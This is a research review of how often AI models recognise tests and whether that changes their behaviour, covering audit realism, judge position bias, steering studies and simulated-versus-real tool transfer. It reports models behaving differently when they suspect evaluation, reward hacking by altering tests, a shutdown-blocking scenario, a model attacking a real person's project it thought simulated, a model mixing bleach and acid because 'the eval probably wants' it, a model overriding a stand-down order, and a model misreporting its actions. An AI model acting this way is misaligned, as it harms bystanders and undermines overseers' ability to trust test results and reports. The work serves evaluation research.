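Measured rates of suspicion also depend on the threshold for counting it. Souly and colleagues counted any mention of a possible test, however tentative. With reasoning turned on, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned one in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but this is weak evidence because the institute could not read its full reasoning. Because a Petri auditor may roll back a conversation when the target becomes suspicious, Souly and colleagues report separate figures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches. The figure for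 the last branch would tend to be the lowest, because the auditor may already have discarded branches in which the target was suspicious.

In prompted classification, the tester asks the model whether a session came from a test, either by adding a final question to the agent's session or by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model. This shows whether a model can recognise a test even if it would never have raised the possibility itself. But asking the question invites suspicion, and the answers can be poorly calibrated. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 rate sessions from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), its ratings clustered around a few values, and it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

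OpenAI evaluated its simulated tools with a realism win rate, which only requires a judge to choose between two transcripts, not assess one on its own. OpenAI's discriminator compared two versions of the same turn. Kissane and colleagues paired each audit with unrelated real sessions, so their judge could also rely on differences in subject matter.

### How test-like ordinary tests are

Williams and colleagues applied two measures, prompted classification and spoken suspicion, to real ChatGPT conversations, simulated deployment and several traditional tests. The traditional tests ranged from a mathematics exam and software tasks to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. The researchers also counted any reasoning about the oversight process, which they call metagaming. GPT-5.2 produced all the responses, and separate copies of it acted as detectors.

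| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the session as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model reasons about the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Model states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. With prompted classification, the detector therefore labeled at most about 14% of simulated sessions as tests, compared with nearly all traditional ones.

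Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because a mathematics exam question is openly a test question, and a model that recognises it as one has not detected any deception. A test can also be recognisable when someone asks about it without arousing suspicion during the task. The detector identified nearly all the software and mathematics tests, but GPT-5.2 never stated during them that anyone was testing its alignment. The scheming and cheating scenarios are a more serious problem because the model did state such thoughts during them, far more often than in real use.

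The low rates for simulated deployment are also expected in this comparison, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own recent conversations, in which neither the requests nor the earlier replies were invented. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are also reassuring, though they used another model's conversations. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would voice awareness of being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 turns, and the actual figure was 2.2. GPT-5.2's rate in real use had been about 10.3. All of this evidence comes from chats.

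### What real materials can repair

An auditor with no real conversation to continue can still use material from real products. Kissane and colleagues gave the Petri auditor a library of system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from such products, which it could copy or adapt. They tried this on five audits for reward hacking, defined here as altering a test so that faulty code appears to pass. In each audit, the user asks for a bug fix and forbids changes to the tests, but one test is impossible to pass.

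Over 50 audits, the average realism win rate against real Claude Code sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Prompted ratings also improved, and spoken suspicion fell. The library also helped with three harmless tasks, such as training a classifier, where the request itself gave no cause for suspicion. A library with less relevant codebases was only slightly less effective, although the auditor was more likely to ignore it and invent a project.

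In a more dramatic scenario, the target learns that a new version will replace it and has a chance to block the shutdown. With the library, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the story with more realistic detail raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. A real codebase makes the surroundings more convincing, but the agent still has to believe that someone left a shutdown script where the agent could edit it. This agrees with the UK institute's finding that the task was the main remaining sign.

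The library also did not improve tests for flattery in ordinary chats. These tests consist mostly of the user's own words, and giving the auditor many real messages for inspiration did not make the messages it invented much more believable.

### Judges that go by position

The size of these improvements depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both tend to rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second. In a comparison of ten invented sessions, about shutdown and scheming, with ten real ones, moving the invented session from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5.

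Showing each pair in both orders does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the judge simply picks the second transcript in a share b of pairs, and otherwise picks the invented one at its true rate w. With balanced order, the measured win rate is:

b/2 + (1 − b)w

Suppose a judge sees a real transcript and a simulated one in random order and has to pick the real one. If it picks the second transcript regardless of content in 40% of comparisons, and mistakes the simulation for the real one in 5% of the rest, it will pick the simulation 23% of the time. A judge that always picked the second transcript would pick the simulation 50% of the time, which is also the score of a perfect imitation.

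The same judges distinguished invented sessions from real ones much more reliably when they rated one transcript at a time. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave every invented session a lower average score than every real one. If their choices in pairs had matched these scores, they would never have picked an invented session. But in balanced pairs, Sonnet 4.5 picked the invented session 28% to 45% of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so 4% to 7% of the time. Under the formula above, Sonnet's preference for the second transcript would account for at most about 21 percentage points, so seeing two transcripts together must also make its choices less accurate in some other way.

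Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge for the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, and it shows the same preference with audits built from real materials. Position bias can't explain much of the 4.6%, because a strong bias with balanced order would have produced a higher figure. It could explain part of the 32.8% if the judge relies more on position when the differences are subtle. The direction of the improvement is well supported because the other two measures agree, but its size is uncertain. Testers would do better to report the win rate for each order separately, along with ratings of single transcripts.

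The choice of real sessions also affects the result. Kissane and colleagues tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts as well. The judge's reasoning sometimes relied on features such as length, apparently because the audit differed from the other transcripts and not because long sessions are typical of tests. Pairing each audit with a single real session makes this shortcut harder, but a judge can still tell them apart by subject if the real sessions are all routine and the audits are all dramatic.

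### Suspicion in real use

Models also mistake real situations for tests. OpenAI's detector misclassified 5.38% of real conversations, including some in which people were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it rated harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so models may differ in which scenarios they rate as realistic.

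Even a small false-alarm rate matters when tests are rare. If 1% of sessions were tests, and a detector flagged 99% of the tests and 5.38% of the real sessions, only about 16% of the flagged sessions would be tests, so an agent that assumed every flagged session was a test would usually be wrong.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by a real person outside the test, whom it described as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the model's reasons. One was that the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. From this the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Because the file is about as likely to appear in either case, by Bayes' rule it should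 barely have changed the model's estimate. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning about the maintainer, all of which led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Each detail should therefore appear about as often in the test as in real use, so that it doesn't help the agent tell the two apart. Rejected cards and unreachable sites, for example, should stay in the test at about their natural rate. A test world that aroused no suspicion at all would be more convincing than the real one. Souly and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the task. If real use contained the same sensitive requests as the tests, those requests would arouse similar suspicion in both, and the tests would still be representative.

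The rate at which a model voices suspicion in a test should be compared with the rate in real sessions of the same kind. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations, the models voiced suspicion of a test about 1% of the time. For a test built on such requests, 1% would be a better result than zero. Aiming for zero also tempts testers to lower the rate without making the simulated world more realistic. Kissane and colleagues tried having the auditor roll back and rewrite its message whenever the target voiced suspicion. This reduced voiced suspicion in the final branches, but they gave up the approach. Such a procedure can select conversations in which the target suspects a test but does not mention it.

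## Whether noticing a test changes what the agent does

An agent that suspects a test might still behave exactly as it would in real use. The argument that artificial environments make agents look safer than they are therefore needs four premises:

1. The agent can tell a test from real use.
2. It does so during the task, without anyone asking.
3. It acts on that belief.
4. Acting on the belief makes its conduct safer.

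Let s_T be the share of test sessions in which the agent suspects a test, and s_R the same share in real use. Let h₁ be the rate of harm when the agent suspects a test and h₀ the rate when it does not. If h₁ and h₀ are the same in tests and in real use, the test understates the real rate of harm by:

(s_T − s_R) × (h₀ − h₁)

Suppose the agent on the shared server suspects it is being tested in 20% of tests and 1% of real sessions. It deletes the colleague's folder in 10% of the sessions in which it is suspicious and 30% of the others. Overall, it deletes the folder in 26% of tests and 29.8% of real sessions, so the test understates the risk by 3.8 percentage points. If suspicion instead made the agent more likely to delete the folder, the test would overstate the risk.

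### Recognising a test, asked and unasked

*WARP* (Li, Chew and colleagues) studied six frontier models on four prompt-injection benchmarks: WASP, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and DoomArena. Asked to classify the purpose of 4,608 trajectories, the models labelled more than half of those from each benchmark as evaluations. To show that the models can recognise a test, we would also need to know how often they label real sessions as evaluations, because a model that called every session a test would score 100%.

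Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran a similar exercise that included real conversations, using 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Twenty-four models did better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some of that skill was only recognizing exam-style formatting. On a set of prompts whose format didn't indicate their purpose, the best score was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508.

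Models mention a test much less often when nobody asks about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a session, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A tester who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed less.

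The true share of sessions in which Opus 4.6 suspected a test is probably between 2.3% and 45.5%. If suspicion lowered its rate of harm by 20 percentage points and it never suspected a test in real use, the tests would understate the risk by 0.5 to 9 points.

Researchers have tried to narrow this range by looking for suspicion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal that separated tests from real conversations in all six open-weight models examined. But the correlation between this signal and what a model wrote about being tested was below 0.19 for every model. The models may have recognised the tests without saying so, or the signal may have tracked something else, such as the style of the prompts.

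To help settle such questions, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, while keeping any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's activations, and none was reliable. The model is of little use so far for studying agents. Even when it was told in its instructions that it was in an evaluation, it produced the sign in only 6.3% of runs on AgentHarm and 0.4% on another agent benchmark.

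A model can behave differently in a test without mentioning that it suspects one, at least if it was trained to do so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add a certain kind of annotation to their code more often during evaluations. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The models still added the annotations more often in evaluations, by 7 points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one.

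### Telling an agent that it is being tested

The clearest evidence that agents act on a belief that they are being tested comes from *WARP*. Li, Chew and colleagues added a statement to DoomArena tasks telling the agent that it was in an evaluation. The success rate of attacks fell by 10.9 percentage points, which is about half the 22.3% rate on unmodified tasks. A neutral statement of the same length produced no such drop, so the longer prompt was not the cause.

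The researchers controlled which agents received the statement, so the result shows that the statement caused the change. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of a frozen clock or a made-up identifier. An agent can hardly miss a sentence in its instructions, but it may never look at these details, or they may raise its suspicion only slightly.

The original tasks also aroused some suspicion already. The statement raises the suspicious share from s_T to 1, so the experiment measures (1 − s_T) × (h₀ − h₁). If agents never suspect a test in real use, the amount by which the original benchmark understates the risk is:

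10.9 × s_T / (1 − s_T)

The benchmark understates the success rate of attacks by 1.2 points if agents suspected a test in 10% of the original runs, and by 10.9 points if they suspected one in half of the runs. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on how often agents suspect a test without being prompted, which is the quantity researchers measure least well.

Both figures rest on the assumption that telling an agent about a test has the same effect as the agent working out that it is being tested. But an explicit statement can also act as a warning. An agent that reads about an evaluation may check webpages more carefully for hidden instructions, as it might after any reminder to be careful. A neutral sentence doesn't control for this.

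Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Since these opposite claims both reduced compliance, part of the effect probably comes from drawing attention to the stakes. A better control for the *WARP* experiment would be a sentence that mentions security but not testing.

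Li, Chew and colleagues also built a benchmark of 50 more realistic tasks, on which attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time. These tasks were designed to be more challenging as well as more realistic, with attacks that adapt, so they would probably have fooled more agents even if the agents had known about the test. The increase should therefore not be credited entirely to lower suspicion.

### Changing the suspicion inside the model

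Some researchers alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing the prompt. They use steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations, or subtracting one, while it works. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing patterns associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention being tested less and misbehave more, as expected if suspicion had been restraining it.

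However, the same intervention could weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, investigated this in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They found the neurons whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was being tested, and fixed them at their ordinary level. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests.

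Refusals fell even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, so the loss of such remarks could not explain the drop there. When the researchers fixed 30,000 units, the refusal rate on those questions dropped from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing 30,000 random units lowered it only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention while preserving each unit's direct contribution to refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals. They estimate that the absence of written suspicion explains 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals and that unspoken suspicion explains at most 39% to 47%. If other models resemble QwQ-32B, steering experiments could make the effect of suspicion look about twice as large as it is.

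Studies that edit a model's reasoning have had mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed the rate of covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that such edits had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five. Many models may recognise a test without changing their behaviour.

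### Suspicion and unsafe actions in robot tasks

*SayDo*, the benchmark for models that control robots, has eleven tasks that each combine a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, someone asks the robot to make up a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. *SayDo* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others.

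The benchmark presents each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The models voiced suspicion about three times as often when they gave a single response as when they acted step by step, and they were also unsafe less often. Suspicion may have made them safer, but it was not randomly assigned, so the difference in setting could explain both results.

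That pattern can produce a gap even if suspicion has no effect. Suppose DeepSeek is unsafe in 15% of its 440 single-response episodes and 75% of its 220 step-by-step episodes, whether or not it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 30% of the single-response episodes and 10% of the step-by-step ones. Most episodes with suspicion would then come from the safer, single-response settings. As a result, 24% of the episodes with suspicion and 38% of those without it would be unsafe, almost exactly the reported figures.

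The episodes also differ in other ways. An obvious hazard could make the model both refuse and wonder whether someone planted it. When the model refuses, the simulated operator argues with it up to three times, so episodes with refusals contain more reasoning in which suspicion can appear. Comparing episodes with and without suspicion within the same task and setting would remove some of these problems.

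The comparison between single-response and step-by-step settings is more useful to a tester. Across all six models, 21% of single-response episodes and 43% of step-by-step episodes were unsafe, although both settings included the information that revealed the hazard. In one task, the only free place to put a kitchen knife is a child's toy box. Models put it there in 4 of 240 single-response episodes and 69 of 120 step-by-step episodes.

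The increase came only from the three open-weight models. Between the first chat setting and the simulated arm, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3 and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B. As a group, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no measurable increase.

A chat test would therefore have badly understated the risk from the open-weight models, but suspicion is probably not the main reason. Most of the spoken suspicion came from DeepSeek, yet Kimi K3's rate rose by 68 points. *SayDo* suggests that these models' safety training covered conversations much better than control of a robot.

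### When suspicion makes an agent less careful

An agent that suspects it is being tested still has to guess what the tester wants. In one *SayDo* episode, DeepSeek considered that it was in "a simulated eval" and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed bleach with acid.

Models' guesses about what a test measures may explain why suspicion of being tested has opposite effects in different studies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases where Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about ability. An agent asked to free disk space might similarly mistake the job for a test of competence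 and delete more than it should.

An agent may also be less cautious because it thinks nothing is real. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that models that detect a test sometimes comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. Nayan and colleagues saw this in some models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one small model's compliance with harmful requests by 30 points but hardly changed the average over 35 models.

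*Why did my model do that* argues that test results are harder to interpret when a model works out what the test measures than when it only notices that its world is artificial. That may be true of attempts to game a score, but believing the world is fake can also do damage, as with the invented flight reservation and Mythos 5's attack on a real software project.

There is also evidence for the more usual view that models behave more safely when they notice a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates measured safety. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that had learned how evaluations are designed scored as safer, even if they never mentioned a test.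 Both results fit a model that refuses more when it thinks someone is checking for refusals. A model can easily guess that this is being checked when a request is blatantly harmful, but it is harder to guess what a test is checking when an agent has to choose between finishing a job and stopping to ask.

### Making the same audits more realistic

If suspicion hides misconduct, a more convincing test should reveal more of it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried this with Petri audits, in which one model invents the user and the tools. Their main method, critique refinement, has these steps:

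1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
2. A separate copy of the target model criticises each draft and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the more realistic of the two versions. Each draft goes through two rounds of this.
4. The four surviving versions compete in pairs, and the audited agent sees only the winner.

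Ahlqvist and colleagues ran this on 149 scenarios and asked each target to compare the audits with real sessions. Judge models also scored how concerning each target's behavior was.

| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary audit | Realism win rate, refined audit | Concerning conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
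| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

All four models voiced less suspicion, though GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with. The results for the other three are consistent with suspicion having hidden misconduct. But even the best of the refined audits still lost about three comparisons out of four, so these models could still have recognised many of the audits.

A second method, DISH, changes the target's surroundings but not the auditor's messages. It runs the target inside the program that real users use, such as Claude Code for a Claude model, and intercepts the traffic so that the auditor can control what the target sees. The target therefore receives the genuine system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders. In coding scenarios, DISH raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically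 significant.

DISH had little effect on how often the tested models said they suspected a test. Concerning behavior rose slightly in most of them but fell slightly in GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Kissane and colleagues gave their auditor real codebases and found no significant change in reward hacking.

### A more realistic test may be a different test

Critique refinement changed what happened in the audits as well as how convincing they looked. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the refined audits contained less open talk of harm, put less pressure on the target and built up more slowly. They were also longer, and the share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

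In one scenario, the target monitors emissions at a power station and can send an alert to the regulator. In the ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 found that the company was reporting false readings, and it alerted the regulator even though a manager had ordered it to stand down. In the refined audit, emissions stayed within permit limits, no manager gave such an order and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised system and referred the remaining question to management. It may have behaved better because the audit was more convincing, or because it never faced the situation that had led it to alert the regulator.

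The opposite happened with Sonnet 4.6 in a scenario about an illegal drug market. The ordinary audit made the site's purpose explicit, and the model refused nine times. In the refined version, the instructions resembled those of any online shop, and a customer asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then objected one turn later. A request with less obvious warning signs is harder to refuse, whether or not the model suspects a test.

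The longer audits gave Opus 4.8 more work to report than the shorter ones did, and so more opportunities to misreport it. In one, it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file.

GPT-5.5's refined audits followed their instructions less closely, because it tended to neglect the audit's purpose when it acted as the critic. This does not explain the results, since its score for concerning conduct fell by almost the same amount in audits that stayed on topic. However, two audits can both follow an instruction to test whether an agent takes drastic action and still present very different temptations.

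To isolate the effect of suspicion, a tester would have to keep the events the same and change only the signs of a test. On the shared server, both versions would contain the same full disk, folder and request, but only one would have placeholder names and a stopped clock. A higher rate of deletion in the more convincing version would be much better evidence that suspicion had been restraining the agent.

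### Realism that removes misconduct

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) used an automated audit similar to Petri to study sabotage by agents based on Google's Gemini models. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the study found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. If the agents had been holding back from sabotage because they suspected a test, greater realism should have led to more of it.

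One possible explanation is that the artificial tests caused the sabotage. A model that finds a motive, an opportunity and a hint arranged for it may continue the story the tester seems to have written. But removing the hints also removes pressure that might have led an agent to sabotage even if it believed everything it saw, so the combined result does not show how much of the drop came from realism and how much from having fewer hints.

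A sabotage rate near zero could still be misleading if the agents never noticed the opportunity, or if they recognised the test without saying so. But a tester can't dismiss a low rate for these reasons while accepting every increase in misconduct as proof that the agents had misbehaved less because they suspected a test.

### Which direction the evidence supports

| Models and tasks | Likely error of the more artificial test | Main weakness of the evidence |
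|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models facing prompt injection in DoomArena | Understates risk | The experiment stated the test outright, which may also have served as a warning |
| Open-weight models refusing openly harmful requests | Often understates risk, but a hypothetical framing can reverse this | Steering can change refusal directly |
| Three open-weight models controlling a robot | Understates risk substantially | Suspicion is probably not the main cause |
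| Three closed models controlling a robot | No clear error | Only eleven tasks |
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in broad audits | Understates risk | The refined audits contained different events |
| GPT-5.5 in the same audits | Overstates risk | The refined audits often lacked the original provocation |
| Gemini agents with opportunities for sabotage | Overstates risk | Realism and nudges changed together |

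No single correction can fix all of these errors, even for models tested on the same scenarios. On a subset of about 50 scenarios, GPT-5.5 scored 0.25 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.23 for concerning conduct in ordinary audits, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the refined audits, which were more realistic, Sonnet 4.6's score rose to about 0.35 while GPT-5.5's fell, so a developer choosing the safer of the two would have switched from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.5.

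## How well results carry over to real tools

The ordinary and refined Petri audits were both simulations, so comparing them shows that realism changes a model's score, but doesn't show which score is closer to how the model behaves with real tools. To find that out, a tester has to give an agent the same tasks twice, once with substitute tools and once with real ones.

### Four kinds of transfer

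Results from a substitute environment can carry over in four ways:

- **Rate:** the agent acts unsafely about equally often in both environments.
- **Ranking:** the safest model in the simulation is also the safest with real tools.
- **Verdict on each case:** if the agent deletes the colleague's folder in the simulation, it would also delete it on the real server.
- **Kinds of failure:** the simulation reveals the same sorts of mistake that real use would.

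Results can carry over in one respect, such as the ranking of models, their rates of unsafe acts or the kinds of unsafe acts, without carrying over in the others. If a simulation doubles every model's rate of unsafe acts, the ranking carries over but the rates do not. An agent could also act unsafely in 20% of tasks in both environments, but delete files in one and leak passwords in the other.

Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks once in each environment:

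| | Unsafe with real tools | Safe with real tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Safe in simulation | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The failure rates look close, at 25% in simulation and 20% with real tools. McNemar's test, which compares the 20 tasks that were unsafe only in simulation with the 10 that were unsafe only with real tools, gives p ≈ 0.10, so most testers would report no significant difference. Yet 20 of the 50 simulated failures (40%) did not happen with real tools, and the simulation missed 10 of the 40 real failures (25%). The two rates barely limit how large the overlap could be, since with 50 failures in one environment and 40 in the other, anywhere from 0 to 40 tasks could be unsafe in both.

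Some of the disagreement may come from the model's sampling rather than the tools. Suppose that, in any environment, the agent always acts unsafely in 15 of the tasks, never does in 125, and does so half the time in the other 60. On average, two runs would then give 30 tasks that are unsafe both times, 15 unsafe only in the first run, 15 only in the second, and 140 in neither. Sampling alone would therefore produce almost the same table. A tester needs to run the tasks at least twice with the real tools to see how often real results disagree with each other.

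### When people judge whether a failure is real

Li and colleagues report that human evaluators judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were valid real-world risks. They call the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate.

The term "false positive rate" usually means the share of safe cases that a test wrongly flags, which would be 20 out of 160, or 12.5%, in the 200-task example. ToolEmu's 31.2% is instead the share of flagged failures that are false, which is 40% in that example. A reader who took the 31.2% in the usual sense would think that ToolEmu wrongly flags nearly a third of safe runs.

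The validation also covers only failures that ToolEmu found. Suppose a simulator runs 10,000 sessions and flags 100, of which 69 are valid. If 0.5% of the other 9,900 sessions would have caused harm with real tools, the simulator has missed about 50 harmful sessions. Reviewing the flagged sessions more carefully would not reveal them.

Judging a failure plausible is also different from reproducing it. A reviewer could easily have accepted the simulator's false report that `rm -r` had deleted the colleague's dataset through a link. Running the command would have shown that the report was false. It would also have shown what the agent did next, which may depend on the tool's exact response.

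The 68.8% figure is useful evidence that most of ToolEmu's findings deserved attention. But it applies to one simulator built on a 2023 model, and newer simulators need their own validation. Liu and colleagues similarly say that a good score on *EnvSimBench* shows that a model can reproduce specified behaviour, but that whether this ability transfers to environments with unwritten rules needs a separate check.

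### Live and cached tools on the same tasks

*MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of paired test that ToolEmu's validation lacks, though not for safety. Its 500 requests are based on anonymised records from a map service, and many leave something unsaid. For example, a user who has just arrived by train and asks how to reach a hospital probably has no car, so the agent should suggest public transport.

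The agents use 22 tools for jobs such as finding places and planning routes. In normal scoring, the system looks for an exactly matching stored response, then for one with a similar meaning. If both fail, GPT-5.3 writes a response. For 100 of the requests, Bai and colleagues also ran two agents with the live tools. The scores below are percentages:

| Measure | GPT-5.3, cached | GPT-5.3, live | Qwen3.6-plus, cached | Qwen3.6-plus, live |
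|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the stated request | 93.5 | 92.2 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| Meets unstated needs | 62.1 | 63.8 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Chooses the right tools | 43.9 | 42.8 | 49.3 | 46.3 |
| States facts that match the tools' responses | 87.4 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| Efficiency | 44.7 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.1 |

The cached score is higher in seven of the ten comparisons and about half a point higher on average across all ten. No difference exceeds three points. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that real services sometimes return empty or incomplete results, while cached and simulated results tend to be complete and well formed.

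The comparison between the two models was less stable. Qwen3.6-plus led on four of the five measures in both settings, but the two models swapped places on efficiency. Qwen's lead on factual accuracy grew from 1.6 points with cached tools to 6.8 points with live ones, because GPT-5.3 did worse with live tools and Qwen did better. Bai and colleagues conclude that the cache preserves the relative results, which is fair for four of the measures. But they give only averages, so the verdicts on individual requests could have changed much more than the averages show. Without repeated live runs, it is also unclear which differences are larger than chance would produce.

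This is still a cleaner test than Cheng and colleagues' test for *GroupTravelBench*, where even the online mode checked the cache first. However, it measures task quality, and the tools it describes mainly look things up. An empty response lowers a map agent's score by a point or two. An agent with permission to delete files might react to the same response by trying something more drastic, and OpenAI considers unexpected tool failures a common trigger of misaligned behaviour. If so, the cached tools leave out the responses most needed for safety testing.

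Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Validity*, tested a method for choosing tools on 120 solvable queries from StableToolBench, a benchmark designed for reproducible tool use. With cached execution, their method solved 10 or 11 more queries than the strongest rival method with each of four models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, it solved 35 queries and the rival solved 25. The researchers give a similar warning that these completion rates may not transfer to live services that fail. The advantage may carry over better than the rates themselves because it appeared with every model, but the experiment had no live condition to confirm this.

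Substitutes for real tools may overstate or understate an agent's ability. A cache that fills its gaps with plausible responses may make an agent look slightly too capable, while *UItron* found that comparing an agent's steps with recorded ones can make it look less capable than it is.

A tester can also compare single responses instead of whole runs. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal applications, works out a real tool's state before each recorded call and loads it into a coded imitation of the tool, so that both respond to the same call from the same state. The imitations scored about three times as high as a simpler baseline on two measures of textual similarity, mainly because the baseline returned generic errors instead of the server's specific ones.

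For safety, textual similarity is a poor guide to whether a response is right, since "Folder deleted" and "Folder not deleted" differ by one word but mean opposite things. Restoring the state first is worth copying, but a safety tester would then compare the resulting states and let the agent continue from each.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The most direct comparison with a live service comes from Nubank, a bank whose AI agents provide customer support in Brazil. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested these agents with Snowglobe, a simulator that generates both the customers and the tools' responses. Some of the researchers worked for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

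One study compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries, all of which had served real customers. It used 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones for each version. GPT-4.1 Mini scored both sets for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a replacement card or giving a long-winded answer.

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.67, so five of the six pairs of versions were in the right order. With only four versions, a random order would do at least that well one time in six, so the ranking is weak evidence by itself. The scores also differed in size, with the worst version scoring 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in real use.

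Alcobaça and colleagues also tested a second simulator, prompting GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customers and tools directly, with the same kinds of background material but without Snowglobe's planning. The version that did best with real customers came last in this simulator. Both simulators could be described as a language model playing the customer, but a developer who relied on this one would have rejected the right version.

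Snowglobe's simulated conversations were not especially lifelike. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. Experts who read 100 conversations with the tool calls removed correctly labelled 77 of them as real or simulated. A simulation can apparently be easy to recognise and still rank most versions correctly, at least for this kind of work.

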